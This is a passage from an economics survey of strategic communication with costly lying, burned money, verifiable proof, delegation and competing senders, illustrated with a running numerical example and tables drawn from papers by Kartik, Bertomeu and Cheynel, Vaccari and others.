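In the running example the sender burns 2bt in state t, so with b = 0.1 it burns 0.1 in state 0.5 and 0.2 in state 1. For general payoffs, *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) gives the amount burned in state t as the integral, over all states below t, of the sender's marginal gain from being thought slightly higher. In the running example this gain is 2b in every state, so the integral is 2bt.

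A sender in a low state does not copy a sender in a high state because he gains less from a higher action. Burning another 0.01 of money raises the action by 0.05, for example from 0.45 to 0.5. In state 0.5 the sender's favourite action is 0.6, so the change reduces his loss by 0.0125, which is more than he burns. In state 0.4 his favourite is 0.5, and the change reduces his loss by only 0.0025.

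Workers all value a higher wage equally, so they could separate in this way only if they were indifferent between the amounts they could burn. If a worker had to burn s − 1 to earn the wage s, he would be left with 1 whatever he did, and would have no reason to choose the amount that matches his ability. The three models therefore separate the states by different means.

| Signal | Marginal gain from seeming higher | Marginal cost of the signal | What keeps low states from copying high ones |
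|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1 | 1/t | Education costs them more |
| Inflated message | 2b | 2k(ρ(t) − t) | The same message is a bigger lie, and a higher action is worth less to them |
| Burned money | 2b | 1 | A higher action is worth less to them |

When lying costs are very weak (a tiny k), they work almost like burned money. The messages are so far above every state that a given message costs almost the same in all of them, so separation comes almost entirely from the sender's preferences over actions.

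Austen-Smith and Banks also claimed a more general result. They argued that shortening the first interval of any cheap-talk equilibrium moves every later cutoff down, which leaves space at the top for states that reveal themselves by burning money, without reducing the number of intervals below. Kartik found a mistake in the proof. When a cutoff moves, the receiver's actions on either side of it move too, and the formula in the proof left this effect out. With it included, the later cutoffs move down under the regularity assumption that Crawford and Sobel used to rank equilibria, which the running example satisfies, but they need not do so in general.

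In Kartik's repair, the sender behaves as before in every interval but the last, where he reveals every state by burning money. At b = 0.1, he still says "low" and burns nothing below the cheap-talk cutoff of 0.3. In state 0.3 he burns 0.0525, which makes him indifferent between getting the action 0.3 and getting the action 0.15 without burning anything. Above 0.3, he burns 0.2 more for each unit of the state. The babbling equilibrium has only one interval, so applying the same construction to it reveals every state. The error therefore does not affect the result that burned money can support full revelation.

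The sender must have enough to burn, however. In any fully revealing equilibrium of the running example he burns 0.2 more in state 1 than in state 0, so a budget below 0.2 rules out full revelation. Kartik proved that as the budget shrinks to zero, the set of states that can be revealed shrinks to the bottom of the scale and every equilibrium approaches a cheap-talk equilibrium. A shrinking lying cost leaves full revelation intact on an unlimited scale, because the sender can make up for a low k with a larger lie, whereas a budget caps his total cost.

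### Proof and silence

Full revelation needs no costly signal if the sender can prove what he says. Sobel defines a game with verifiable information as one in which each type has a signal that no other type can send. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, which are of this kind, the receiver learns the sender's type.

The reason is that silence unravels. Suppose first that the sender always wants the state to seem higher and that he says nothing in any state. The receiver's best action is then 0.5, so the sender would do better to prove any state above 0.5. Once he does, the receiver infers from silence that the state is below 0.5 and chooses 0.25, so the sender also proves states between 0.25 and 0.5. This continues until only the lowest state is left and the receiver treats silence as the worst possible news.

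With a bias of only 0.1, the steps differ but the result is the same. If the receiver responds to silence with 0.5, the sender also prefers to prove any state below 0.3, since 0.5 is too high for him there, so he stays silent only in states from 0.3 to 0.5. Their average is 0.4, and if the receiver responds to silence with 0.4, the silent states become those from 0.2 to 0.4. Repeating this moves the silent group down until it reaches the lowest state and shrinks to nothing. The sender can't stay silent in any group of states when the bias b is positive, because in a state above the group's average, proof brings an action that is b below his favourite and silence brings one that is lower still.

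Proof has to be free for full revelation. Suppose it costs 0.03. In the running example, the sender then stays silent in every state below 0.2, and the receiver responds to silence with 0.1. In state 0.2 the sender is indifferent. Silence gives him an action 0.2 below his favourite, a loss of 0.04, while proof costs 0.03 and leaves a loss of 0.01 from the action. Kartik notes that his model becomes one of this kind if lying is impossible and a precise statement costs more than silence.

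His extension with free silence, which left the pool at the top in place, assumes a large bias because the two older traditions disagree most there. Silence can't reveal any state above 0, because senders in lower states would also stay silent, at no cost. Senders in every state above 0 would have to reveal it with an inflated claim, and the claims run out as before.

The cost intensity determines how far the equilibria are from either tradition. For b = 1 and equally likely states from 0 to 1, the cutoffs are as follows.

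| Cost intensity k | States that reveal themselves |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | none |
| 1 | below 0.09 |
| 10 | below 0.84 |
| 100 | below 0.98 |
| lying impossible | all |

There is another equilibrium in which the sender is silent in every state and the receiver ignores whatever he hears, but the D1 criterion excludes it.

Kartik also allows vague statements, such as "the state is between 0.4 and 0.9". He assumes that a vague statement costs as much as some precise claim within its range, and nothing if the range contains the truth. The receiver responds as he would to the lowest claim in the range, here "0.4". A sender in state 0.6 does better by saying "0.6", which is also free and brings a higher action. A sender in state 0.2 might as well say "0.4", which costs no more. No sender gains by being vague, so the equilibria survive.

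The same skepticism sustains full revelation when the scale is unlimited. In the running example, if a sender in state 0.36 stays silent, the receiver chooses 0 and the sender loses 0.21, more than ten times his equilibrium loss of 0.02.

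## Who pays for full revelation, and is it worth having?

In the fully revealing equilibrium the receiver's action equals the state, so he loses nothing. The sender gets an action b below his favourite and also bears a lying cost. He would get the same action if the receiver already knew the state, so his exaggeration only stops the receiver from thinking the state is lower than it is.

In high states the lie approaches b/k, so the lying cost approaches k(b/k)² = b²/k, and the sender's total loss approaches

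b² + b²/k.

With b = 0.1, the sender's total loss is 0.02 at k = 1, 0.11 at k = 0.1 and 1.01 at k = 0.01. The loss from the action stays at 0.01 throughout, but the total grows without limit as k falls toward zero.

A harsher penalty for each lie therefore reduces the sender's total lying cost, which in high states falls from 0.01 at k = 1 to 0.001 at k = 10. If he must face lying costs on an open-ended scale, he is better off when k is larger.

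### Two regimes of the lying cost

In low states the lying cost follows a different formula. The rate at which it rises from state to state, 2b − c′(v) for a general cost, is here

2(b − kv).

At the bottom of the scale, the lie v is zero and the cost rises with t at the rate 2b. This rate falls to zero as v approaches b/k. The cost is therefore close to 2bt when t is small relative to b/k, and close to b²/k when t is large. The two approximations are equal at t = b/(2k), which is 0.05 in the running example and 5 when k = 0.01.

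A sender who burned money would burn the same amount, 2bt, in state t. The table compares the lying cost with the money burned when b = 0.1.

| Cost intensity k | State 0.1 | State 1 | State 10 | State 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Burned money | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

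The cost levels off when the lie v reaches b/k, as a comparison of two neighbouring states shows. A sender in the lower state would copy the higher state's message unless it cost him more than his own, by 2b per unit of distance between the states. The same message costs a sender in the higher state less, by 2kv per unit, because it is closer to the truth for him. When v reaches b/k, this reduction equals the 2b increase, so the cost stops rising.

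When k is tiny, the saving stays negligible until the lie is very large, so the sender's lying cost rises by nearly 2b for each unit of the state over a long stretch of the scale. A tiny k can therefore produce full revelation on an open-ended scale and still leave the sender with a large loss. At k = 0.001 and state 100, he claims about 184, and his lying cost of 7.1 is about seven hundred times his loss from the action.

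### Would the sender rather say nothing?

Once the sender knows the state, staying silent does not help him, however small k is. If he stays silent, he loses (t + b)², which is t² more than b² + 2bt, the most he can lose by exaggerating.

The sender can avoid lying costs only by refusing to communicate before he learns the state, as a firm does when it adopts a rule against publishing forecasts. The receiver learns nothing from this silence. Suppose that b = 0.1, every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and claims can go as high as the equilibrium needs. If the sender refuses, the receiver chooses 0.5 and the sender's expected loss is 1/12 + b², or about 0.093. If he communicates, his expected loss is b² plus the average lying cost, and that cost approaches 0.1 as k shrinks. He prefers to refuse only if k is below about 0.006.

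If the states run from 0 to a higher limit T, the sender's lying cost averages at most bT, while he loses T²/12 on average if the receiver stays ignorant. For T above 12b, which is 1.2 here, he never wants to refuse. He dislikes a badly matched action almost as much as the receiver does, so he values informing the receiver. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, by contrast, the sender gets the same average action whether or not the receiver learns anything. Before he knows the state, he expects lying costs to bring him no benefit, so he would refuse at any k.

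Cheap talk is harder to beat, because it conveys some information without any lying cost and leaves the sender with an expected loss of only 0.041. He does better with lying costs once k is above about 0.21, and at k = 1 his expected loss is 0.019. So a lying cost can help the sender too, because it makes him believable.

The comparison changes once the sender knows the state. At k = 1 he prefers the lying-cost equilibrium in states between about 0.19 and 0.41 and in states above 0.69. In other states, the vague message of the cheap-talk equilibrium happens to lead to an action near the one he wants. In state 0.55, for example, the message "high" leads to an action of 0.65, exactly the one he wants.

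### When credulous receivers pay

If a receiver may take messages literally, exaggerating is risky for the sender even without lying costs, because a credulous receiver might act on the claim. Kartik and colleagues solve a case in which the receiver is credulous with probability α. In state t the sender claims t + b/α, where b is the sender's bias. A sophisticated receiver subtracts b/α and learns the state, while a credulous one overestimates it by b/α.

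The credulous receiver believes the claim and loses (b/α)², while the sender's expected loss is b²(1/α − 1). With b = 0.1 and one credulous receiver in ten, the sender overstates by 1. A credulous receiver loses 1 and a sophisticated one loses nothing, so the average loss is 0.1. That is about three times the receiver's loss under cheap talk, so in this case full revelation leaves receivers worse off as a group.

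Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, written with financial advisers in mind, points out that sophisticated investors gain from the presence of credulous ones, while credulous investors lose from the presence of sophisticated ones. The adviser exaggerates more when more investors are sophisticated. If he addresses a whole market at once and cares only about its average response, he loses nothing by exaggerating. Kartik and colleagues show that the credulous investors then overshoot just enough to make the average action his favourite in every state.

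If every receiver is credulous, the sender claims t + b and the receiver chooses that action. He loses b², or 0.01, which is less than the 0.031 he loses when he interprets free messages rationally.

### Letting the sender decide

A rational receiver can get the same result by delegating the decision to the sender, who then chooses t + b and loses nothing. The receiver has to commit not to interfere, because once he sees the choice he can work out t and would want to change the action.

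Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegation with cheap talk. By delegating, the receiver gives up control but avoids the loss of information that comes with cheap talk. Dessein showed that the receiver prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to his uncertainty about the state. He also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the receiver worse off.

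With equally likely states and quadratic payoffs, the receiver prefers delegation to cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys anything, that is, for every b below 1/4. The receiver still prefers delegation to babbling up to b of about 0.29. The sender also prefers delegation, since it gives him his favourite action in every state.

When the bias b is small, the receiver loses much less under delegation (b²) than under cheap talk (about b/3). At b = 0.01, the losses are 0.0001 and 0.0033. In Ottaviani's draft, the cheap-talk loss shrinks only with the square root of b, but that result comes from a missing square in the formula. Most of the cheap-talk loss comes from the long intervals at the top.

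The receiver can do slightly better by limiting which actions the sender can choose. Ottaviani cites Bengt Holmström's result from the 1970s that the best rule in this example lets the sender choose any action up to 1 − b. This reduces the receiver's loss at b = 0.1 from 0.01 to 0.0087.

Lying costs reverse Dessein's ranking. Kartik proves that if k is at least 1/4 and b is below 3/16, the receiver does better by listening than by delegating, even though claims end at the highest state and some states must pool. For such k there is an equilibrium with a single pool at the top, and that pool is at most 4b long. A pool of length p costs the receiver p³/12, so his loss is at most

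(4b)³/12 = 16b³/3,

which is less than b² whenever b is below 3/16. With a small bias, the loss from pooling shrinks with the cube of b and the loss from delegation only with its square. The same bound shows that listening also beats Holmström's limited delegation for b below 0.15.

For larger biases, Kartik proves that some finite k is high enough that, at every b, the receiver does better by listening to the sender than by letting him decide. His numerical results indicate that k = 1/4 is enough. Above a bias of 0.29 the result is trivial, since even ignoring the sender is better for the receiver than letting him decide.

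A k of 1/4 is enough to make listening better than delegation, but some biases need less. At b = 0.1, listening is better once k exceeds about 0.13. At k = 0.1 the receiver loses 0.013 by listening, so he should still delegate. The next table lists the arrangements for b = 0.1, with all states between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Arrangement | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
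| No communication | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Cheap talk, two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Lying cost, k = 1, claims up to 1 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |
| Lying cost, k = 1, no limit on claims | 0 | 0.019 |
| Delegation | 0.010 | 0 |
| Delegation with actions up to 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

Both players prefer the lying cost to cheap talk, but they disagree once delegation is possible. By insisting on reports rather than delegating, the receiver reduces his own loss by 0.01 and increases the sender's by 0.019. If the payoffs are in money and the players can pay each other, the sender could offer 0.015 for the right to decide, and both would gain. High on an open-ended scale, the players' combined losses are b² + b²/k with lying costs and b² with delegation, so the same bargain is available at every k. The bargain fails if the receiver cannot commit to leaving the decision to the sender, and then he has to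 rely on what the sender tells him.

### How much does signalling waste?

Economists have long known that signalling is wasteful, but had few general results on how wasteful it is. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, measure the waste as the cost of a sender's signal divided by what he would gain if he could prove his type for free instead of passing for the lowest type.

Suppose that the gain from being thought type t is proportional to t^β, and that the cost of any given signal falls with the sender's type as t^(−σ). A high β means that rewards rise steeply, and a high σ means that higher types have a large cost advantage. The wasted share is then the same for every type:

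β/(β + σ).

In the textbook version of Spence's model, the wage equals ability, education costs z/t and abilities start at 0. Both exponents are 1, so workers waste exactly half of the gain. (In the earlier example, where abilities started at 1, the formula does not apply directly. The ablest worker there spent 0.75 to raise his wage by 1.)

The formula does not depend on the difficulty of the signal or the size of the reward. For example, doubling the cost of education leaves workers' spending on it unchanged. Making the cost more convex does not help either. Frankel and Kartik show that this holds whenever the cost is a product of two factors, one for the signal and one for the type. Competition does matter, because N contestants signaling for one prize waste (N − 1)/N of the gain when σ = 1 and types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

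A lying cost is not such a product, because it depends on the gap between message and state, so the cost intensity k affects the waste. In high states, doubling k halves the lying cost, and doubling the weight that the sender puts on the action quadruples it. A sender in state t gains 2bt + t² if the receiver knows the state instead of taking it to be 0. The share of this gain that he wastes varies with the state. In the running example it is 58 per cent in state 0.02, 5 per cent in state 0.36 and less than 1 per cent in state 1. As the state approaches 0, the share approaches 100 per cent at any k.

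Frankel and Kartik also ask when the information is worth the waste. In their example, firms compete for workers and invest more in those they believe to be able. If no worker signals, nobody wastes anything, but every firm invests as if its worker were average. Separation is better if the share of the surplus that remains after signalling, σ/(β + σ), exceeds the share that firms can capture without knowing which workers are able.

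The second share depends on how widely ability varies. With β = 2 and abilities equally likely between 0 and some maximum, firms that know only the average capture three quarters of the surplus. Separation is then worthwhile only if signalling wastes less than a quarter, which requires σ above 6. With more varied abilities, a smaller σ is enough. In the running example, full revelation is clearly worthwhile at k = 1, because the sender's average lying cost is about 0.009 and each player avoids the 0.083 loss from the receiver knowing nothing.

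## Does full revelation survive noise, hidden motives or a rival sender?

The receiver in the running example recovers the state by subtracting a discount calculated from the bias b and the cost intensity k. This works only because he knows both numbers and each state has one literal description. If the sender's motives are private, or if descriptions are imprecise, the same message can come from several states.

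### Hidden motives

Suppose that half of all senders have a bias of 0.2 and half have none, and that the receiver cannot tell which kind he faces. Let the state be any number, with no region more likely than another, so that the ends of the scale don't affect the calculation. This is a good approximation when states vary much more than lies do. At k = 1 the receiver subtracts 0.1 from each report, as he would if every sender had the average bias of 0.1. A sender with bias b who faces a fixed discount d overstates by (b + d)/(1 + k), so the biased sender overstates by 0.15 and the unbiased one by 0.05. The receiver's action is therefore 0.05 too high when the sender is biased and 0.05 too low when the sender is unbiased.

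The unbiased sender exaggerates even though he wants exactly what the receiver wants. If he told the truth, the action would be 0.1 too low, a loss of 0.01. Overstating by 0.05 halves his total loss.

The receiver's expected loss is now Var(b)/(1 + k)², where Var(b) is the variance of the bias across senders. This is 0.0025 at k = 1 and 0.0001 at k = 9. With a known bias, it was zero at every k. As k shrinks towards zero, the message comes to reveal t + b, the sender's favourite action, and the receiver cannot separate t from b.

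Economists who study company accounts reached this point before anyone added lying costs to cheap talk. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, a set of lecture slides, summarises a model that Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia published in 2000. A manager reports earnings to investors who do not know how much he cares about the share price, so they cannot fully correct for his bias. His payoff is

ya − (k/2)(m − t)²,

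where a is the price and y is his private gain from each unit of it. He overstates earnings by βy/k, where β is the amount by which investors raise the price for each extra unit of reported earnings. Investors respond to a high report with caution, because it may come from a strong firm or from a manager with a high y.

If earnings and motives are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, the report leaves 1 per cent of the investors' uncertainty at k = 10, 32 per cent at k = 1 and 80 per cent at k = 0.1. In the limit as k approaches zero, investors learn nothing about earnings from the report. In the running example the message still carried t + b in that limit, because the sender's favourite action depends on the state. Fischer and Verrecchia's manager wants a higher price whatever the earnings are, so his report depends on earnings only through the lying cost.

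The manager may even benefit from this. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's extension of the model, the formula for his expected payoff implies that, before he learns y, he prefers reporting to being ignored if the standard deviation of y exceeds its average. Reporting gets him a higher price when he cares most about the price and a lower one when he cares little.

Senders can also differ in how easily they exaggerate. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish a person's "natural action", which he would take if nobody drew inferences from it, from his "gaming ability", which determines how easily he can go higher. When the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

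The running example behaves in the same way if b is known to be 0.1 but k is equally likely to be 1 or 1/4. The sender overstates by 0.143 when k is 1 and by 0.229 when k is 1/4. The receiver cannot tell which, so its action is wrong by 0.043 either way. If the sender cares four times as much about the action, which is equivalent to dividing both values of k by four, the error rises to 0.055.

Showing people's actions to more observers can therefore leave the original observers less informed, as Frankel and Kartik find. In Kartik's example of employees who rate their own skills, the training department would learn more from the forms if the managers who decide on bonuses never saw them.

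### Words that fit the facts loosely

A job applicant's degrees and grades describe his ability only roughly, even if he reports them with complete honesty. Bertomeu and Cheynel build this into a model in which the literally correct message is t + n, where n is the misfit between the language and the state. The sender knows both t and n. In the simplest version, his payoff is

a − (k/2)(m − t − n)² − (e/2)(a − t)².

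The first term means the sender always wants a higher action. The second is the lying cost, measured from the literally correct message. The third is a deception cost of intensity e, which depends on how far the receiver's estimate is from what the sender knows. The paper also lets the sender be unsure of the state. Both t and n are normally distributed with mean zero, and the paper looks for an equilibrium in which the receiver's action is a constant plus βm.

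Without a deception cost, the sender does best with

m = t + n + β/k.

The state and the misfit affect the sender's payoff only through their sum, so his report includes all of the misfit. Raising k only shrinks the overstatement β/k. If t and n have the same variance, half of the receiver's uncertainty remains at every k. More severe punishment therefore makes misstatements smaller without making reports more informative.

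With a deception cost, the sender has a reason to correct for the misfit, since it would otherwise distort the receiver's estimate. The response β is then the positive solution of

eβ² − (e − kΔ)β − k = 0,

where Δ is 1 plus the ratio of the variance of n to that of t. The message now contains only the fraction k/(k + eβ²) of the misfit. The table shows the outcome when both variances are 1.

| Cost intensity k | Uncertainty left, e = 0 | Uncertainty left, e = 1 | Average overstatement, e = 1 | Sender's expected loss, e = 1 |
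|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 48% | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 1% | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.01% | 99 | 49 |

A lower lying cost lets the sender depart more freely from the literal wording, which he does to filter out the misfit. As k approaches zero, the receiver comes to learn the state completely, however loose the language is, but inflation and the loss described earlier grow without limit. At exactly k = 0, no lying cost ties messages to their literal meaning, and the only linear equilibrium is babbling.

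The paper warns against taking this limit literally. A second linear equilibrium also exists for every positive e, in which the receiver treats higher messages as worse news. It conveys much less, and the sender prefers it when k is small. So even in the model, near-complete revelation at a tiny k requires the players to settle on the ordinary reading, in which higher messages are better news.

### How strong should the lying cost be?

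The deception cost turns a sender who always wants more into one with a limited bias of 1/e, because the sum a − (e/2)(a − t)² is largest at a = t + 1/e. The sender in the running example already has a limited bias, so he too filters out part of any misfit.

If his bias is also private, his message can be written as a constant plus a weighted average of two quantities, the action he wants, t + b, and the literally correct report, t + n. The weights are 1 and k. On an unlimited scale with all states equally likely, the receiver's expected loss is

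[Var(b) + k²Var(n)]/(1 + k)².

A higher k reduces the error from the hidden motive but increases the error from the misfit. The loss is smallest when k equals Var(b)/Var(n). If biases of 0 and 0.2 are equally likely and the misfit has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best k is 1 and the loss is 0.005. The loss rises to 0.0083 at k = 0.1 or k = 10. Bertomeu and Cheynel combine hidden motives, loose language and a deception cost, and also find that raising the lying cost informs the receiver better at first and worse later.

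They also find that a very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost comes close to full revelation at the lowest expected loss to a sender whose motives are known. The sender then corrects almost the whole misfit, so he departs from the literal wording by about n and loses (k/2)Var(n) on average. He also overstates by about 1/k and loses another 1/(2k). The sum is smallest when k is 1 divided by the standard deviation of n, and it then equals that standard deviation. Adding a third penalty, mainly on statements that are both untrue and deceptive, can bring his expected loss close to zero.

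Such a scheme requires someone who can tell whether the receiver was misled. In an online appendix, Bertomeu and Cheynel consider an enforcer who sees the message and the literally correct report but never learns the state. The deception penalty then has no effect, because the enforcer would have to know the state to punish false beliefs, and the sender again passes on the entire misfit. The enforcer can still punish false statements by comparing them with an accounting standard.

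### Private anchors

The misfit can also come from the sender's own methods. A stock analyst must justify his price target with his own valuation model, which investors do not see. Bertomeu calls such a private benchmark an anchor and assumes that the sender bears a cost for moving his report away from it. Two analysts who agree about a company's value may report different numbers because their models differ.

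He too finds that communication approaches full revelation as the cost becomes small. He explains that when k is small, the sender inflates so much that reports spread over a wide range, which makes differences between anchors relatively minor. In the noiseless running example with states from 0 to 1, the highest message rises from about 1.1 at k = 1 to about 4.8 at k = 0.01, so an anchor that is off by 0.1 matters much less.

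Bertomeu also finds that as the cost intensity goes to zero, the sender's expected reporting cost approaches the average amount of money he would have to burn to reveal every state. With the running example's payoffs and states from 0 to 1, this is 0.1, the same limit as without noise. If there is no lowest state and the conflict of interest does not fade, the expected cost becomes infinite.

The result depends on an assumption about which equilibria the players reach. Bertomeu assumes, but does not derive, that the receiver's response to the messages of the noiseless curve approaches the fully informed one as the cost vanishes. This is plausible for small noise.

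With the lying cost held fixed, private anchors leave the receiver uncertain. In a version with normal distributions and quadratic payoffs, the remaining uncertainty does not depend on the sender's bias, so it persists even when the two players want nearly the same thing. Cheap talk, by contrast, becomes almost perfectly informative in that case. Bertomeu shows that when the bias is small enough, both players prefer cheap talk to anchored reports, and even to a combination of the two.

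### False beliefs and false words

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, argue that dishonesty is costly only if it changes what people believe. A person who announces at noon that it is midnight, for example, has lied but misled nobody. Messages in their model have no literal meaning. Each equilibrium prescribes a message for every state, and if the sender sends a different one, he bears a cost proportional to the distance between the belief he causes and the belief the prescribed message would have caused.

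They apply this to the running example's payoffs, without a lying cost, and measure the distance between beliefs by the difference in their means. If the sender bears a cost of α per unit of distance, an equilibrium can reveal every state as long as α is at least 2b, which is 0.2 here. A proportional lying cost must reach the same threshold to make him tell the truth.

Below that level, a lying cost still lets the sender reveal every state through inflated messages, which cost him something even if nobody believes them, but a deception cost does not. The receiver's beliefs are correct in any fully revealing equilibrium, so the sender bears no deception cost there however much he inflates his messages, and a small deviation always costs him α per unit.

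Below the threshold, the sender's best equilibrium divides the states into intervals, as in cheap talk with a bias of b − α/2. At α = 0.1 the effective bias is 0.05, which allows three intervals instead of two. At α = 0.18 it is 0.01, which allows seven. Eilat and Neeman prove that no equilibrium reveals some states and pools others. A step of a given size has the same deception cost everywhere on the scale, so a sender who can separate neighbouring states anywhere can do so everywhere.

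A deception cost must have a kink at the truth to produce full revelation on its own. Convexity does not help as it does with lying costs. Suppose the deception cost were e(a − t)², which is flat at the truth. The sender's favourite action would move from t + b to t + b/(1 + e), so his bias would shrink but never vanish. Without a lying cost, he would still be playing a cheap-talk game.

The two papers also differ on whether a deception cost helps the sender. In Eilat and Neeman's model, a higher cost never hurts him in his best equilibrium, because he never deceives there and so never incurs it. It only makes him more believable. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, a higher cost always hurts him. He incurs it because the misfit keeps the receiver's beliefs from being exactly right, and it also makes the receiver respond more strongly to messages, which leads to more inflation. The effect on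 the sender therefore depends on whether he can avoid the cost by keeping to what the receiver expects or will sometimes incur it because words are imprecise.

### Two senders with opposed interests

A receiver who distrusts one adviser may consult a second with the opposite bias. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two senders who both know the state and bear a cost for misreporting it. The receiver chooses between two options, such as adopting or rejecting a policy, and is better off adopting if the state is positive.

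For example, suppose adoption is worth t + 1 to the first sender and t − 1 to the second, rejection is worth nothing to either, and each sender's lying cost is (m − t)². When t is between −1 and 1, the first sender wants adoption and the second wants rejection.

Fully revealing equilibria exist. In one, the second sender always tells the truth, while the first says "1" in every state from 0 to 1 and tells the truth in all other states. The first sender's claim of "1" is credible because making it in a negative state would cost him more than adoption is worth to him.

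But this equilibrium depends on the receiver holding an odd belief. Suppose the state is 0.5 and the first sender saves his lying cost by saying "0.5". The receiver hears "0.5" from two senders with opposed interests, yet she must reject the policy to deter the first sender from doing this. She could more sensibly conclude that the second sender is telling the truth, as he always does, and that only the first has departed from his usual message. Vaccari proves that requiring beliefs of this more sensible kind eliminates every fully revealing equilibrium, and every other equilibrium in which the receiver always makes the right choice. This requirement also eliminates every equilibrium in which neither sender randomises.

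He therefore turns to what he calls direct equilibria, in which a higher report from either sender makes adoption look strictly better when the reports conflict, and the receiver is indifferent in two borderline cases. Such equilibria always exist and are essentially unique. Each sender tells the truth with some probability and otherwise misreports by a random amount, so neither can be sure how large a lie he would need to prevail.

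In the example, the receiver sides with whichever report is further from zero when the two point in different directions. In a positive state the second sender either tells the truth or claims that the state is negative, so the receiver learns the state exactly whenever his report is positive. Vaccari's formulas give these probabilities:

| State | Receiver learns the state | Both senders tell the truth | Receiver chooses wrongly |
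|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 16% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 49% | 4% |
| 0.4 or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The table is the same for negative states, with the senders' roles exchanged. When the state is far from zero, the sender who opposes the right choice could change the decision only with a lie that costs more than winning is worth, so both senders tell the truth. Close to zero, a lie that changes the decision has a low cost, and the receiver is wrong almost half the time. These mistakes do her little harm because the two options are nearly equal in value.

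With a convex cost, a sender who misreports is more likely to tell a large lie than a small one. This is because the distribution of his lies must keep his opponent indifferent between responses, and each additional step costs the opponent more to match than the last.

Vaccari applies the model to courts. In 1998, Hyun Song Shin showed that when evidence is fully verifiable, a judge always learns more from two opposed parties than from investigating the case herself, and he conjectured that this might not hold otherwise. Vaccari confirms the conjecture by showing that the judge may do better investigating the case herself when the parties can distort the evidence at a cost.

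## Where do lying costs come from, and do they have the right shape?

If the cost of lying is convex, the sender exaggerates until exaggerating slightly more would cost him as much as he would gain, and the receiver can correct for the exaggeration. If the cost is fixed or capped, he may never reach that point. The shape of a real sender's cost depends on why lying is costly for him. An auditor may fine him, forging the evidence may take work, some listeners may take him at his word, or he may dislike lying.

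### Fines after audits

Suppose an auditor checks a share p of all reports, always discovers the true state, and fines the sender f(v) for overstating by v. The expected cost of lying is p × f(v), which is convex only if the fine is. Whatever p is, a fine proportional to the lie gives a proportional expected cost, and a flat fine gives a fixed one. In the running example, an auditor who checks one report in ten can make the sender report the true state with a flat fine of 0.1, or with a fine of twice the overstatement. Full revelation fails if the flat fine is smaller, whereas a smaller proportional fine leads the sender to inflate his claims in proportion to the state.

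The cost can still be convex if auditors are more likely to notice large lies. Suppose the chance of detecting an overstatement of v is 0.5v and the fine is 2v. The expected cost is then 0.5v × 2v = v², the cost in the running example with k = 1. This cost is strictly convex even though the chance of detection and the fine are both linear in v.

| | Flat fine F | Fine of r per unit of the lie |
|---|---|---|
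| Fixed chance p of detection | fixed cost pF | proportional cost prv |
| Chance qv, rising with the lie | proportional cost qFv | quadratic cost qrv² |

The bottom row cannot hold for very large lies, because a probability cannot exceed one. A more realistic auditor checks a random sample of entries and finds something false with probability 1 − e^(−v/2). With a fine of 2v, the expected cost is close to v² for small lies, and in high states the sender overstates by about 0.104 instead of 0.1. The cost stops being convex at a lie of 4, and its marginal rate then falls toward 2, the rate of the fine. That is still ten times the sender's marginal gain of 0.2, so the loss of convexity does not make larger lies worthwhile.

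A small fine may not limit large lies, even if detection is good. With a fine of 0.1v and a detection chance of 1 − e^(−10v), the expected cost of a small lie is about v². But the marginal cost never exceeds about 0.11, so the lies keep growing with the state until the scale ends. An agency that wants the convex shape therefore needs a fine steep enough to outweigh the sender's gain when he is sure to be caught. More frequent audits cannot make up for a fine below that rate.

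### Catching the lie without a fine

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies a receiver who cannot fine the sender but sometimes detects a lie. The state and the claims both run from 0 to 1. If a claim is false, the receiver privately learns that it is false with probability p before he acts, but he does not learn the true state. The sender has no lying cost, so the receiver can punish him only by choosing an action he dislikes.

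With quadratic payoffs, full revelation can be an equilibrium even if the probability p that a lie triggers a warning is small. Suppose the sender tells the truth in every state and the receiver believes every claim that comes without a warning. Warnings then never occur in equilibrium, so the equilibrium concept leaves open what the receiver infers from one. Suppose he infers state 1 if the claim was below 0.5 and state 0 otherwise. A liar who claims m then gets the action m with probability 1 − p and an action at least 0.5 away from m with probability p.

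The sender most tempted to say m falsely is the one whose favourite action equals the average of this lottery. His expected loss is the lottery's variance, p(1−p) times the squared distance between the two actions. The variance is smallest for the claim "0.5", where it is p(1−p)/4. Telling the truth costs him b². Nobody wants to lie, then, if

p(1−p)/4 ≥ b².

At b = 0.1, this requires p to be at least 0.042, so the receiver needs to catch only about one lie in 24. At b = 0.01, catching one in 2,500 is enough.

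Balbuzanov remarks that lie detection can explain where lying costs come from, but the cost it produces is not convex. In state 0.6 the sender's favourite action is 0.7, and if the receiver catches him exaggerating he gets 0, whether he exaggerated by 0.01 or by 0.3. This punishment works like a fixed cost that is high enough to make him honest. Since honest claims never exceed the highest state, full revelation is still possible when claims have an upper limit, where a convex lying cost cannot produce it.

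Better detection does not always help. At b = 0.1, full revelation is possible for p up to about 0.984, fails between that value and 1, and is possible again when detection is certain. It fails because a sender can lie in order to be caught. Suppose p = 0.99 and the state is 0.9, so the sender's favourite action is 1. If he says "0.1", the receiver almost certainly detects the lie and responds with 1. The sender's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.0081, less than the 0.01 he loses by telling the truth.

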